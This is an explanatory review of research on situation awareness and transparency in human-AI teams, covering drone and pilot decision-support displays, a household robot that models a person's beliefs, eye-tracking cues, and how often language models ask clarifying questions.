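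| 3. Forecast | Drone 2 will arrive in 14 to 19 minutes, depending on a headwind that is hard to predict. It will have enough fuel to return. |

An operator who sees only the first level can approve or reject the plan but has little to judge it by. If she knows the army stopped firing an hour ago, the second level shows her that the program is avoiding the range unnecessarily. If the boat's crew has just radioed that they can stay afloat for 15 minutes, the third level shows her that the drone will probably arrive too late. She can then order the direct route, which should take 10 to 15 minutes. The program could not have warned her about either awareness gap, because it had no record of what she knew.

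Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels. They suggest that the plan and the forecast may be enough in an emergency. Leaving out the reasons would save reading time, but in this example it would also hide the mistake about the firing range.

They also warn that greater transparency should not always increase trust. An operator who learns from the display that a machine is unreliable ought to trust it less.

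Forecasts are difficult to display because people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although the risk of failure falls from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of single numbers. They also advise military designers to state the chance that a mission will succeed rather than the chance that it will fail, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. This advice is questionable because a 90% chance that a drone will return is the same as a 10% chance of losing it. If the wording changes the operator's decision, the display has influenced her without giving her any new information about the situation. Showing both figures would be fairer.

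### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with college students who directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The students also received four messages, such as patrol reports or notes from their commander, and two of these were relevant to the choice.

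Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The program recommended the wrong plan in three of the eight because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received this information in messages, so they could catch the program's errors by comparing its recommendation with the messages.

The most basic display showed only the plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a diagram. The third added what the program was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results for the second and third displays and the improvement over the first. The other figures can be calculated from these.

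| What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

With the basic display, participants did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. Showing reasons helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good advice but cut their acceptance of bad advice from 33% to 19%, so it made them better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious.

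One objection to transparency is that people need time and attention to read the extra information. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time in this experiment, but *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, describes a follow-up with a different result. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues changed the layout and separated the forecast from the uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface based on the same model, found that people seemed to consider the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they performed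 better. A designer who relied on users' opinions might therefore remove information that was helping them.

The conditions in these experiments favoured transparency, since the information supporting Mercado's recommendations was always accurate and the program erred only because it lacked facts that participants had. In the Mars comparison, however, the explanations supported the advice even when it was wrong. Mercado's results show that accurate reasons help people find what a machine has overlooked, but the experiments did not test the effect of false reasons.

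### An extra fact that made decisions worse

A display can give accurate information and still increase over-reliance. Wright and colleagues, whose work both reviews discuss, asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One version gave no reason, a second gave a reason such as dense fog ahead, and a third also showed how old that information was, for example one hour.

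In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when RoboLeader gave a reason, but also showing the report's age largely removed this benefit. People who saw the age reported more trust in the program than those who saw only the reason, although they performed worse. Mercado's participants trusted their program more and made better decisions with the fullest display.

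The likely explanation is that participants did not know how to interpret the age of the information. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread, and a busy operator who cannot tell which may leave the decision to the program. A forecast of whether the fog would still be there when the convoy arrived would have been easier to use, because participants would not have had to work out what the age meant for their route.

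In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made much less difference. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the program gave reasons. Whether a display helps operators can therefore depend on what they already know and how prone they are to complacency.

### What happens on average

Bhaskara examined five studies of transparency and found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, while adding forecasts or uncertainty had inconsistent effects. None of the studies tested whether transparency gave operators a better mental model of the machine, and only one measured awareness. The idea that a display helps by improving awareness had therefore received very little direct testing.

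Selkowitz and colleagues ran the one study that measured awareness. Participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and answered questions in the style of Endsley's SAGAT. Those who saw the robot's plan, reasons and forecast understood its reasoning better than those who saw only the plan and reasons. They also predicted its future state better than people with either of the simpler displays. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the displays.

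These results support the overall aim of the model but not its one-to-one matching of levels. Under the model, showing the robot's reasons should have improved comprehension, but participants showed no significant gain until they also had the forecast. Perhaps people understand why a robot is taking cover only when they see what it forecasts would happen if it didn't. Leaving out one level may therefore weaken an operator's understanding of another.

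Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies of transparency in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that it improves performance in general. Some displays may still help, because an average can combine displays that help with others that do harm. RoboLeader's second and third versions, for example, differed by a single fact, and a meta-analysis that counted both as transparent would miss that difference.

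*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive correlation between awareness and performance. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a display that improves awareness will also improve decisions. But the analysis did not test transparent displays, and the direction of causation is again unknown.

The kind of explanation may matter as well as the amount. Daronnat (2022) found in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* that basic explanations (level 1) improved performance, while explanations of reasoning (level 2) raised trust. Explanations of the situation also helped participants more than explanations of what to do. Airline pilots said they wanted something similar.

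### What pilots asked for

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a system for choosing a diversion airport, where a flight lands when it cannot continue to its destination. In the example, a passenger was having a heart attack. One mock-up listed nearby airports and marked possible problems, such as heavy traffic or an unreliable helicopter service to hospital. The other asked the pilot to set criteria and then ranked the airports.

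The pilots seemed to prefer the version that marked problems. They said they prepare for diversions throughout a flight by checking where they could land if something went wrong. One had diverted only four or five times in twelve years and doubted that pilots would trust a system they used only then. He said he would need to use the system "in everyday situations" to use it in abnormal ones.

None of them was interested in how the algorithm worked, but all wanted to know where its information came from. One suggested links to the original weather reports and notices so that he could check an entry against documents he already used. Such links would help users find errors in the data, which showing the machine's inputs alone does not reveal.

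The pilots also wanted a guarantee that the system was reliable, because they did not want to assess its trustworthiness during an emergency. When Storath and colleagues asked one pilot what he would do if the system lacked information about a no-fly zone, he answered that a system with so much influence should recognise such things. This demand is reasonable but hard to meet, because designers cannot foresee every fact that might matter. Three interviews are too few to establish what pilots in general want, and the researchers presented their findings as preliminary.

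### Thirty-two pilots and three emergencies

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and others then built a working system and tested it with 32 professional pilots, divided into four groups of eight. Each pilot sat alone at a flight simulator with the system on a tablet beside it.

- The first group had a table of airports with information on runways, weather, fuel and flying time, but no AI support.
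- The second received up to three recommended airports once an emergency began, with coloured marks on values that fell short of the system's criteria.
- The third could consult the table throughout the flight, with coloured marks on possible problems but no recommendations.
- The fourth had the marked table during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a formula that scored each airport on many criteria and added up the weighted scores. In the first scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland. In each scenario, nearly all the pilots chose the airport the system recommended, whether or not they had AI support.

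The third scenario tested whether pilots would notice something the system had left out. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before they were due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, which was close and had good ground connections, but it did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

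| Support (eight pilots in each group) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Pilots with recommendations alone overlooked traffic significantly more often than those with only the table (p = 0.02). The increases in the other two groups were not significant. Showing that hints are safer than recommendations would require comparing the groups that used them. The same one-sided test, applied to the published counts, gives p = 0.30 for recommendations against hints and p = 0.16 for recommendations against the combination. The results favour continuous support, but with eight pilots in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

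The hints also influenced pilots, even without recommending an airport. The system put red marks on slightly wet runways at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots judged the wet runways harmless, and those without AI support barely mentioned them, but many who saw the red marks found the marks hard to ignore. One said they made him look more closely at Hanover. Colours can therefore act as a weaker recommendation even after a designer removes the explicit one.

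Support during normal flight also led pilots to plan earlier. In the heart-attack scenario, many in the fourth group had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go in an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only recommendations first had to check an airport they had not been considering. The fourth group decided 82 seconds faster on average, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

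After the engine failure, all three groups with AI support were faster than the group with only the table, by 85 to 119 seconds. For recommendations alone, the difference again fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers measured time from the moment a pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so the results exclude the minutes that some pilots had spent studying airports beforehand. Continuous support moves some of the work of reading a display to a quieter part of the flight, but does not remove it.

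Preparation helped less when the emergency was not the one a pilot had expected. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, during which the aircraft moved and earlier plans became outdated. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination. In the Hamburg scenario, AI support did not significantly change how quickly they decided.

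Some pilots edited the system's criteria to see how the recommendations changed. One reconsidered his preferred airport when he could not get the system to recommend it. Others relaxed the criteria until their favourite appeared and took the result as confirmation. It was weak evidence, because they had adjusted the system to produce it. Like the Patriot crew who counted a missing transponder reply twice, they treated the result as independent support when it was not. Editing the criteria is still useful when a pilot knows that one of them is wrong, as the drone operator did about the firing range.

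In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the system's greatest benefit was gathering scattered information in one place, which even the version without AI did. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. The pilots most often asked what a displayed figure included, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve.

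One pilot compared the system to a captain who announces a preferred airport and then asks the first officer for an opinion. The first officer will probably agree, so a good captain asks before stating a preference. The same reasoning supports several participants' suggestion that the system show its recommendation only after the pilot has chosen an airport. The comparison also points to a limitation of the experiment, since airliners normally have two pilots and a colleague might have thought of the traffic at Hanover.

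### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which a decision-support system helps people test their own ideas instead of defending its own answer. The person names an option, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. The person can then examine another option the same way.

He illustrates it with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). An ordinary explanation would present mainly the evidence for carcinoma if the system favoured that diagnosis,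 and mainly the evidence against it if it did not.

Miller bases his argument on research on how experts decide, which found that they usually think of a likely answer quickly and then look for evidence that fits or contradicts it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees adopted an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A system supports this process when it responds to the doctor's idea, but interrupts it when it begins with its own recommendation.

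The pilot study partly tests the proposal. The group with continuous hints received no recommendation and formed their own ideas, as Miller suggests. But the coloured marks showed only problems, and pilots could not ask for arguments for an airport. Half of that group still overlooked the traffic at Hanover, so withholding a recommendation was not enough to make those pilots look beyond the system's data.

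Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He also expects his approach to require more mental effort than following a recommendation. He cites experiments in which people disliked having to think before seeing the machine's answer, even though doing so reduced their over-reliance on it. He therefore recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

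A list of evidence can also mislead if it does not show how strong each item is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four signs supporting carcinoma doubles its odds, and each of the three opposing signs divides them by three. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 16/27, or about 0.6. The evidence therefore counts against carcinoma, but a doctor who simply counted the signs would think it supported the diagnosis.

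The system could display these strengths, but if it added them up for every diagnosis, the doctor would only have to look for the highest total, which would effectively be a recommendation. Showing the strengths only for the diagnosis she has selected would preserve more of Miller's idea but would make comparisons slower.

The shortlist of three diagnoses carries a different risk. The doctor could dispute a wrong recommendation, but if the correct diagnosis is one of the four that the system has not highlighted, she may never ask about it. A system used for dangerous diseases should therefore keep an unlikely but serious diagnosis on the list, even if this makes it longer.

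A system also cannot present evidence it does not have. A pilot who asked this one for the case against Hanover would have read nothing about traffic and might have taken the omission as reassurance. The researchers had given the pilots a general warning that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table, but many of them still overlooked the traffic. An entry reading "traffic: not checked" would have been a more specific reminder, if the designers had thought of traffic. One pilot suggested adding a blank column that pilots could fill in themselves, which could hold facts the designers had not foreseen.

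## A household robot that estimates what a person believes

A display can show an operator a machine's plans and reasons, but it shows the same things whether or not she already knows them. To pick out what she is missing, a machine needs to estimate what she believes about the situation. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does this in a house. It keeps an object map, which records where things are, and a belief map, which records where a person probably thinks they are. If the maps differ on where something she needs is, the robot can tell her.

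Both maps contain only object types and locations, so they cover only perception, the first level of awareness. The robot might estimate that a woman knows there is a bottle on the kitchen floor, but it has no estimate of whether she knows the bottle contains bleach or expects her toddler to find it.

### How the robot builds the two maps

The robot has a colour camera and a depth sensor, and it knows its own position. Both maps start as copies of a map the robot made earlier. The researchers assume that someone notifies the robot whenever an object enters or leaves the house. From then on, the robot repeats six steps.

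1. It detects objects in the camera image and uses the depth sensor to work out where each one is.
2. It updates the object map. Within each class, such as cups, it pairs the objects it sees with remembered ones so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. It then moves the remembered objects to their new positions.
3. It looks for the person and estimates which way she is facing from her hips and shoulders, because the direction of a head is hard to judge from across a room.
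4. If it had lost sight of her, it computes a plausible route from where it last saw her to where she is now.
5. At each point on that route, it selects the objects in the object map that would have been in her field of view, leaving out those behind walls.
6. It updates the belief map with these objects, using the pairing rule from step 2.

For example, a boy moves the scissors from the kitchen table to the study while his mother is out, and the robot sees them there. When she comes home, the object map has the scissors in the study, but the belief map still has them on the kitchen table. The robot can tell her where the scissors are before she looks for them.

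If she goes into the kitchen first and sees the bare table, the belief map becomes wrong. She now knows that the scissors are gone, but the robot moves an object on the map only when it estimates that she has seen it somewhere else. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's beliefs, has a better rule, which changes the believed location to "unknown" when a person thoroughly checks the expected place and finds nothing there. Without that option, Kolb's robot would still be right to tell her that the scissors are in the study, but it would wrongly predict that she will go back to the table.

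### The distance between two maps

Kolb and colleagues measure how much two maps differ by pairing objects of the same class so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then adding the totals for all classes. The distance between maps *A* and *B* is the sum over classes *c* of the minimum, over all pairings *f*, of Σ *d*(*a*, *f*(*a*)), where *a* runs through the objects of class *c* in map *A*, *f*(*a*) is its partner in map *B*, and *d* is the straight-line distance.

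Suppose one map has two cups on a long shelf, at 0 and 3 metres, and the other has them at 1 and 3 metres. Pairing 0 with 1 and 3 with 3 gives a total of 1 metre. The other pairing, 0 with 3 and 3 with 1, gives 5 metres. The distance is the smaller total, 1 metre, or 0.5 metres per object. If each map also had one book, and the two positions of the book were 4 metres apart, the distance would be 5 metres, or about 1.7 metres per object.

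The measure treats objects of the same class as interchangeable, so the distance stays at zero if two cups swap places. If it matters which cup is whose, the designer has to give "blue cup" its own class. The average also doesn't show how the error is spread across objects. In a house with 40 objects, an average of 0.35 metres could mean that every object is slightly out of place, which hardly matters, or that 39 are exactly right and the car keys are 14 metres out of place.

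The pairing rule can make a map worse after a correct observation. Suppose the robot remembers cups at 0 and 3 metres, and someone has moved the first one to 2 metres. The robot sees the cup at 2 but not the one at 3. It pairs the cup it sees with the nearest remembered one, at 3, so its map now shows cups at 0 and 2. The cups are actually at 2 and 3, so the map's total error has grown from 2 metres to 3. Seeing both cups at once would correct the map.

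### Three comparisons

The researchers use the distance to answer three separate questions.

| Maps compared | What a large distance means |
|---|---|
| The robot's belief map and the person's actual beliefs | The robot misjudges what she thinks |
| The person's actual beliefs and the world | She is wrong about the house, so there is something to tell her |
| The robot's object map and the world | The robot would misinform her |

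A good result on one of these distances is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a woman may think her cup is at 0 metres when it is really at 5. If the belief map has it at 0 and the object map has it at 4, the three distances are 0, 5 and 1. The robot has estimated her belief perfectly but would still send her to a spot one metre from the cup.

### The rearranged house

Kolb and colleagues tested the robot in VirtualHome, a household simulator. A simulated person leaves a tidy house, and someone shuffles most of the objects while she is away. She returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following her.

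The belief map differed from her beliefs by an average of 0.356 metres per object. The researchers report that this was substantially less than the distance between her beliefs and the objects' actual positions. She still had some false beliefs at the end of the walk, so the robot had useful information to give her.

Part of the 0.356 metres comes from the simulator, which does not report exactly where its cameras point. In a trial where nothing in the house had moved, the distances should have stayed near zero but reached almost 0.25 metres. The researchers attribute more than a third of the error in the main test to this fault.

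Giving the robot perfect information about objects, the person's posture and her route did not help. The error with perfect information was 0.360 metres, and every combination of real and perfect information gave errors between 0.344 and 0.378 metres. Kolb and colleagues conclude that the robot's perception works well. But the result may also mean that perception was easy in this test, because the robot stayed close behind the person. Leaving out step 4, the estimate of her route, made no real difference (0.345 metres). The estimate would matter much more to a robot that spent the afternoon in another room.

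A more serious limitation is that the simulated person's "actual beliefs" came from the robot's own method. She noticed everything in her view and updated her beliefs by the same pairing rule as the robot. The test therefore shows that the robot can work out what such a person has seen, but not that it can tell what a real person believes. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, which mapped objects, found a person and estimated her beliefs, but they did not measure its accuracy.

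### Deciding what to tell her

The robot lists every object that has no object of the same class within a set distance of it in the belief map. A language model then picks the ones relevant to what the person is about to do. Kolb and colleagues tested this step with nine activities, such as making a sandwich or doing the laundry, and 207 questions about whether an object was relevant.

The wording of the request had a large effect. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned about it, its precision was 0.77 (77% of the objects it chose were relevant) and its recall was 0.41 (it found 41% of the relevant objects). When it reasoned about the whole list together, precision was 0.56 and recall was 0.86. The table shows what these rates imply for every 100 relevant objects.

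| | One object at a time | Whole list together |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant objects mentioned | 41 | 86 |
| Relevant objects left out | 59 | 14 |
| Irrelevant objects mentioned | 12 | 68 |

Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect people to prefer fewer suggestions to wrong ones. That is reasonable when the task is making a sandwich, but they also propose a robot that warns factory workers about hazards they have not seen. A robot that left out 59 of every 100 hazards would protect those workers poorly.

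These figures measure only relevance, which the researchers judged against their own list of the classes each activity requires. They do not show how often the person was unaware of the object. The listing rule can also miss a move the person doesn't know about. If someone moves a cup along a shelf from 0 to 2.8 metres, next to another cup at 3 metres, both cups are close to where the person expects one. The robot therefore says nothing, and she may still walk to the empty end of the shelf.

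Even a relevant false belief may not justify an interruption. *GOMA* (2024) treats the decision to speak as a planning problem, in which an assistant tries to reduce only the differences in belief that affect the goal. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires that a false belief be blocking the person's task. In its example, a robot knows that David is wrong about where an apple is, but fetches it from the refrigerator only after he has failed to find it. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, and David only has to search briefly. But if he did not know about a glass on the stairs, waiting for him to run into trouble would make the help too late.

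The programs had difficulty choosing when to help. Zhang and colleagues' program, which keeps separate tables of facts and of each person's beliefs, stepped in at the right time in 35.7% of the simulated episodes that called for help. The best general-purpose model they tested did so in 12.05%. One of the general-purpose models never did anything, so it was right in every episode where nobody needed help and wrong in all the others. Its average score was 50%, not far below the 67.8% for the researchers' program, so the average is a poor measure of how useful a helper is.

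The researchers' program completed 14.4% of tasks, and none when they removed its table of beliefs. This suggests that the table is important, but they had built the rest of the program around it, so a program designed to work without one might complete some tasks.

### Evidence from a person's eyes

Kolb's robot uses the direction of a person's body to infer what she could have seen. An eye tracker can record where she looks, as long as she stays in front of a screen. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested an eye tracker with 25 participants, mostly students with military training. Each commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles along a convoy's route. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system added a message or a flashing red box only if the commander had not looked at the relevant part of the map display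 within three seconds.

Participants scored higher with these cues (p = 0.013) on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. But the improvement appeared only among those who did the session without cues first. Jei and colleagues suggest that this group benefited from practice as well as the cues, and they doubt that the result applies to beginners.

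However, practice could explain the whole pattern even if the cues helped both groups equally. If practice adds five points to everyone's second session and the cues also add five, people who get the cues second will score ten points higher with them. People who get the cues first will gain five points in each session, so their two scores will be equal.

It is less clear how the cues worked. They did not change how quickly participants made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. Some nevertheless remembered acting on messages about lost drones, so people may have used the cues without recognising them as a special feature. The researchers did not measure awareness, so the better scores do not prove that the cues closed any awareness gap. The method also depends on the person facing the tracked display. The tracker covered only one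 of the commander's four displays, so she could miss both an event and its cue while working at another.

### Evidence from what a person does

A mismatch can also show in someone's actions. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, simulated a heart operation in which a surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine, a drug that restores blood clotting. The trainee should give it over five to ten minutes. But anaesthetists give heparin, the drug that protamine reverses, all at once, and a trainee may assume that protamine is given the same way. The error is in the trainee's mental model, so a record of what the trainee has seen would not reveal it.

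The program takes each belief the trainee might hold and calculates how probable his actions would be if he held it. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn these figures into a probability for each belief. The researchers assumed that trainees who misunderstand the task talk to the surgeon less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trainee who understands speaks up in 60% of steps, one who misunderstands speaks up in 40%, and both kinds of trainee are equally common. After three silent steps, the odds that he misunderstands are 0.6³ to 0.4³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

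The trainee misunderstood in 155 of 300 simulated operations, and the program detected 119 of these cases before he gave the drug. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the other 145 operations. Misunderstandings are presumably much rarer in real hospitals. If one trainee in 100 misunderstood, the same error rates would produce about eight correct warnings and 444 false ones in 1,000 operations. A surgical team would soon stop listening to an alarm that was wrong 98% of the time, although Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. The designers could adjust the program to account for how rare misunderstandings are, which would reduce the false alarms but also make it miss more real cases.

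Watching a person for longer gives the program better evidence but leaves less time to act on it. In a second simulation, a nurse went to fetch a tool but might have misheard which one was needed. The program detected 75.9% of the misunderstandings from the first seven steps and 98.5% from the whole sequence of about 30, by which time the wrong tool could already have arrived.

Odd behaviour may also have nothing to do with a false belief. A silent trainee may just be concentrating. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) discusses this problem in robots that learn from people's guidance. If a person steers a robot's arm in a way the robot cannot explain, she may care about something missing from its representation of the task, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop, or her hand may have slipped. The robot can discard her input, give it less weight, or stop and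 ask. More observations would help it tell the two explanations apart, but a robot often has only a few before it has to act.

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a later program with sixty people, each working with a simulated robot teammate they could see only part of the time and could not talk to. For half of them, the program inferred where each teammate was heading. If the pair's plans seemed likely to do more harm than an interruption would, it paused the task and recommended a better plan. Coached teams scored 90.8 at moving boxes, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams, and rescued 6.1 of seven flood victims, compared with 5.3.

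These gains may come more from the advice than from detecting mismatches. The program had a full view of the scene, unlike the participants, and gave them the best plan it could compute. Comparing the program with one that offered the same plans at fixed intervals would show how much the detection contributed. Timing mattered to at least one participant, who complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

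### Seeing is not noticing

Kolb's robot marks an object as known if it was in the person's view. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) tested an earlier version of this idea on 30 people playing a cooking game with a robot. Players could see only the area in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game stopped, as in SAGAT, and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The program predicted their answers from what had been in their view.

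The predictions matched only about 50–75% of the answers, even with half a point for near misses. Assuming that every player knew the true state of the kitchen would have predicted the answers almost as well. Players had quickly seen most of the changes that mattered, but they did not always remember them. Their mistakes came largely from lapses in attention and memory, which the program did not model and the simulated householder of 2026 did not have.

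The objection applies only when the robot infers that a person knows about a change. If a woman has not been in the study since her son moved the scissors there, she almost certainly doesn't know where they are, unless he told her. If she has walked past them, she may not have noticed them. Eye trackers have the same limitation. They can provide strong evidence that a person is unaware of a change by showing that she never looked at it, but only weak evidence that she is aware of it, because people can look straight at a change without taking it in.

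A robot that assumes people notice everything in view will say too little. Suppose someone has moved 20 objects, 12 of them come into the woman's view, and she notices nine. She is unaware of 11 changes, but the robot counts only the eight she could not have seen. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" with the probability that she noticed an object, based on how long it was in view and at what angle. The robot could then weigh the benefit of telling her against the annoyance. With a 75% chance that she had noticed the scissors, a reminder would be worthwhile if the benefit when she needed it was more than three times the annoyance when she did not.

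### When the robot is the one who is wrong

The robot fills the belief map from its object map, so an error in the object map can spread to the belief map. In an example from the cooking game, a player puts a plate on a counter outside the robot's view. Both maps still show the plate in her hands, so the robot finds no gap, even though only the player knows where the plate is.

The robot can also "correct" a person who is right. Suppose it has seen the scissors in the study and estimates that the mother still expects them in the kitchen. While the robot is charging, she finds them and puts them back on the kitchen table. When she is about to wrap a present, the robot tells her the scissors are in the study. She will probably dismiss this, because she has just handled them. If she had moved them a week earlier and half forgotten, she might believe the robot.

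The robot could avoid misleading the mother by reporting what it saw and when ("I saw the scissors in the study at four o'clock"). Knowing a report's age did not help RoboLeader's users, but the mother can interpret that information because she knows whether she has moved the scissors since four.

The robot can also ask the person. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 online participants saw a virtual room with two toys. Fog then hid the room while the toys were swapped. Participants told a robot which side to start on. One version of the robot reported the swap and asked whether to take this toy or go to the other place. Another reported the swap and carried on, and two more did not mention it. Participants rated both versions that reported the swap as more transparent than the two that did not. Transparency ratings did not differ significantly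 between asking and simply reporting, so the main reason to ask is that it lets the person correct the robot.

Her reply also helps the robot update its estimate of what she believes. In a simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues, when the person sent the robot to the other place, she had evidently accepted its report, so the program revised its estimate of her belief. When she ignored the report and told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the program kept estimating that she held the false belief until she saw which toy the robot was carrying.

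### Being watched at home

The robot has to observe where people go and which way they face to keep the belief map accurate. The nine activities in the test included taking a shower and brushing teeth. Kolb and colleagues chose a language model small enough to run locally, partly for privacy, so the robot does not have to send its lists to an outside company. Running the model locally does not protect members of a household from each other. The belief map records what a person does not know about her own home, and a controlling partner or a thief could use that information.

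Designers could limit the harm by having the robot delete each route once it has updated the map, keep out of some rooms, and track only a few classes of object, such as medicines and keys. Observing less might not reduce accuracy much. In the cooking game, the predictions did not get significantly worse when Kolb and Feigh reduced how much of the kitchen the robot could see. But the robot in the game always knew where the player was, and a household robot that stayed out of the bedroom would sometimes lose track of the person.

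## Language-model assistants: why conversation does not guarantee a shared picture

A household robot has to infer what a person believes from where she has been, but an assistant built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) can ask her. It can also answer without asking, and she can't easily tell from a fluent answer whether she and the assistant mean the same thing.

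### One question about a valve

An operator at a water company needs to shut off a pipe for repairs and asks an assistant how many customers will lose water if she closes the valve on Mill Street. The street has two valves, and the assistant looks up the eastern one. It replies that twelve houses will lose water, which is correct for that valve. She meant the western valve, which also supplies a dialysis clinic, and she sends a crew there.

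In a second version, the assistant first asks whether she means the valve at the eastern end or the one beside the clinic. She means the second. The assistant replies that closing it will cut off 40 houses and the clinic. "The clinic too?" she writes, and the assistant confirms. She phones the clinic before she sends the crew.

Only the second exchange contains grounding, the process of checking, acknowledging and correcting that partners use to establish that they understand each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the theory in 1991, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises it. One partner presents something, and the other gives evidence of understanding it, for instance by acknowledging it, asking a question or making a relevant next move. They continue until they understand each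 other well enough for their purpose.

People also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker often gives a rough description, such as "the valve on Mill Street", and leaves the listener to ask for more. That saves work only if the listener does ask. In the first version, the assistant's answer seemed like a relevant reply, so the operator had some reason to think the assistant had identified the right valve.

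### How often models check

The early measurements come from models that newer ones have long since replaced. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. For each message that person wrote, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write an alternative from the same preceding conversation. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had written. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to include any of these. The people giving emotional support asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never asked one in their place.

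Training seemed to be part of the cause. Developers often finish a chat model by training it on pairs of answers to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. When the researchers did this to a small open model, its grounding acts coincided less and less with people's as training went on. In the data they used, 18% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. A rater who sees only one turn of a conversation may well find an answer more useful than a question.

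The researchers also instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions. In the emotional-support conversations, the share of its messages that asked follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the supporters' 28%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting achieved little, which seems too harsh for follow-up questions. GPT-3.5's agreement with the supporters about where to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and two people reached only 0.36. Agreement about where to ask clarifying questions, which would have helped the water operator, remained no better than chance.

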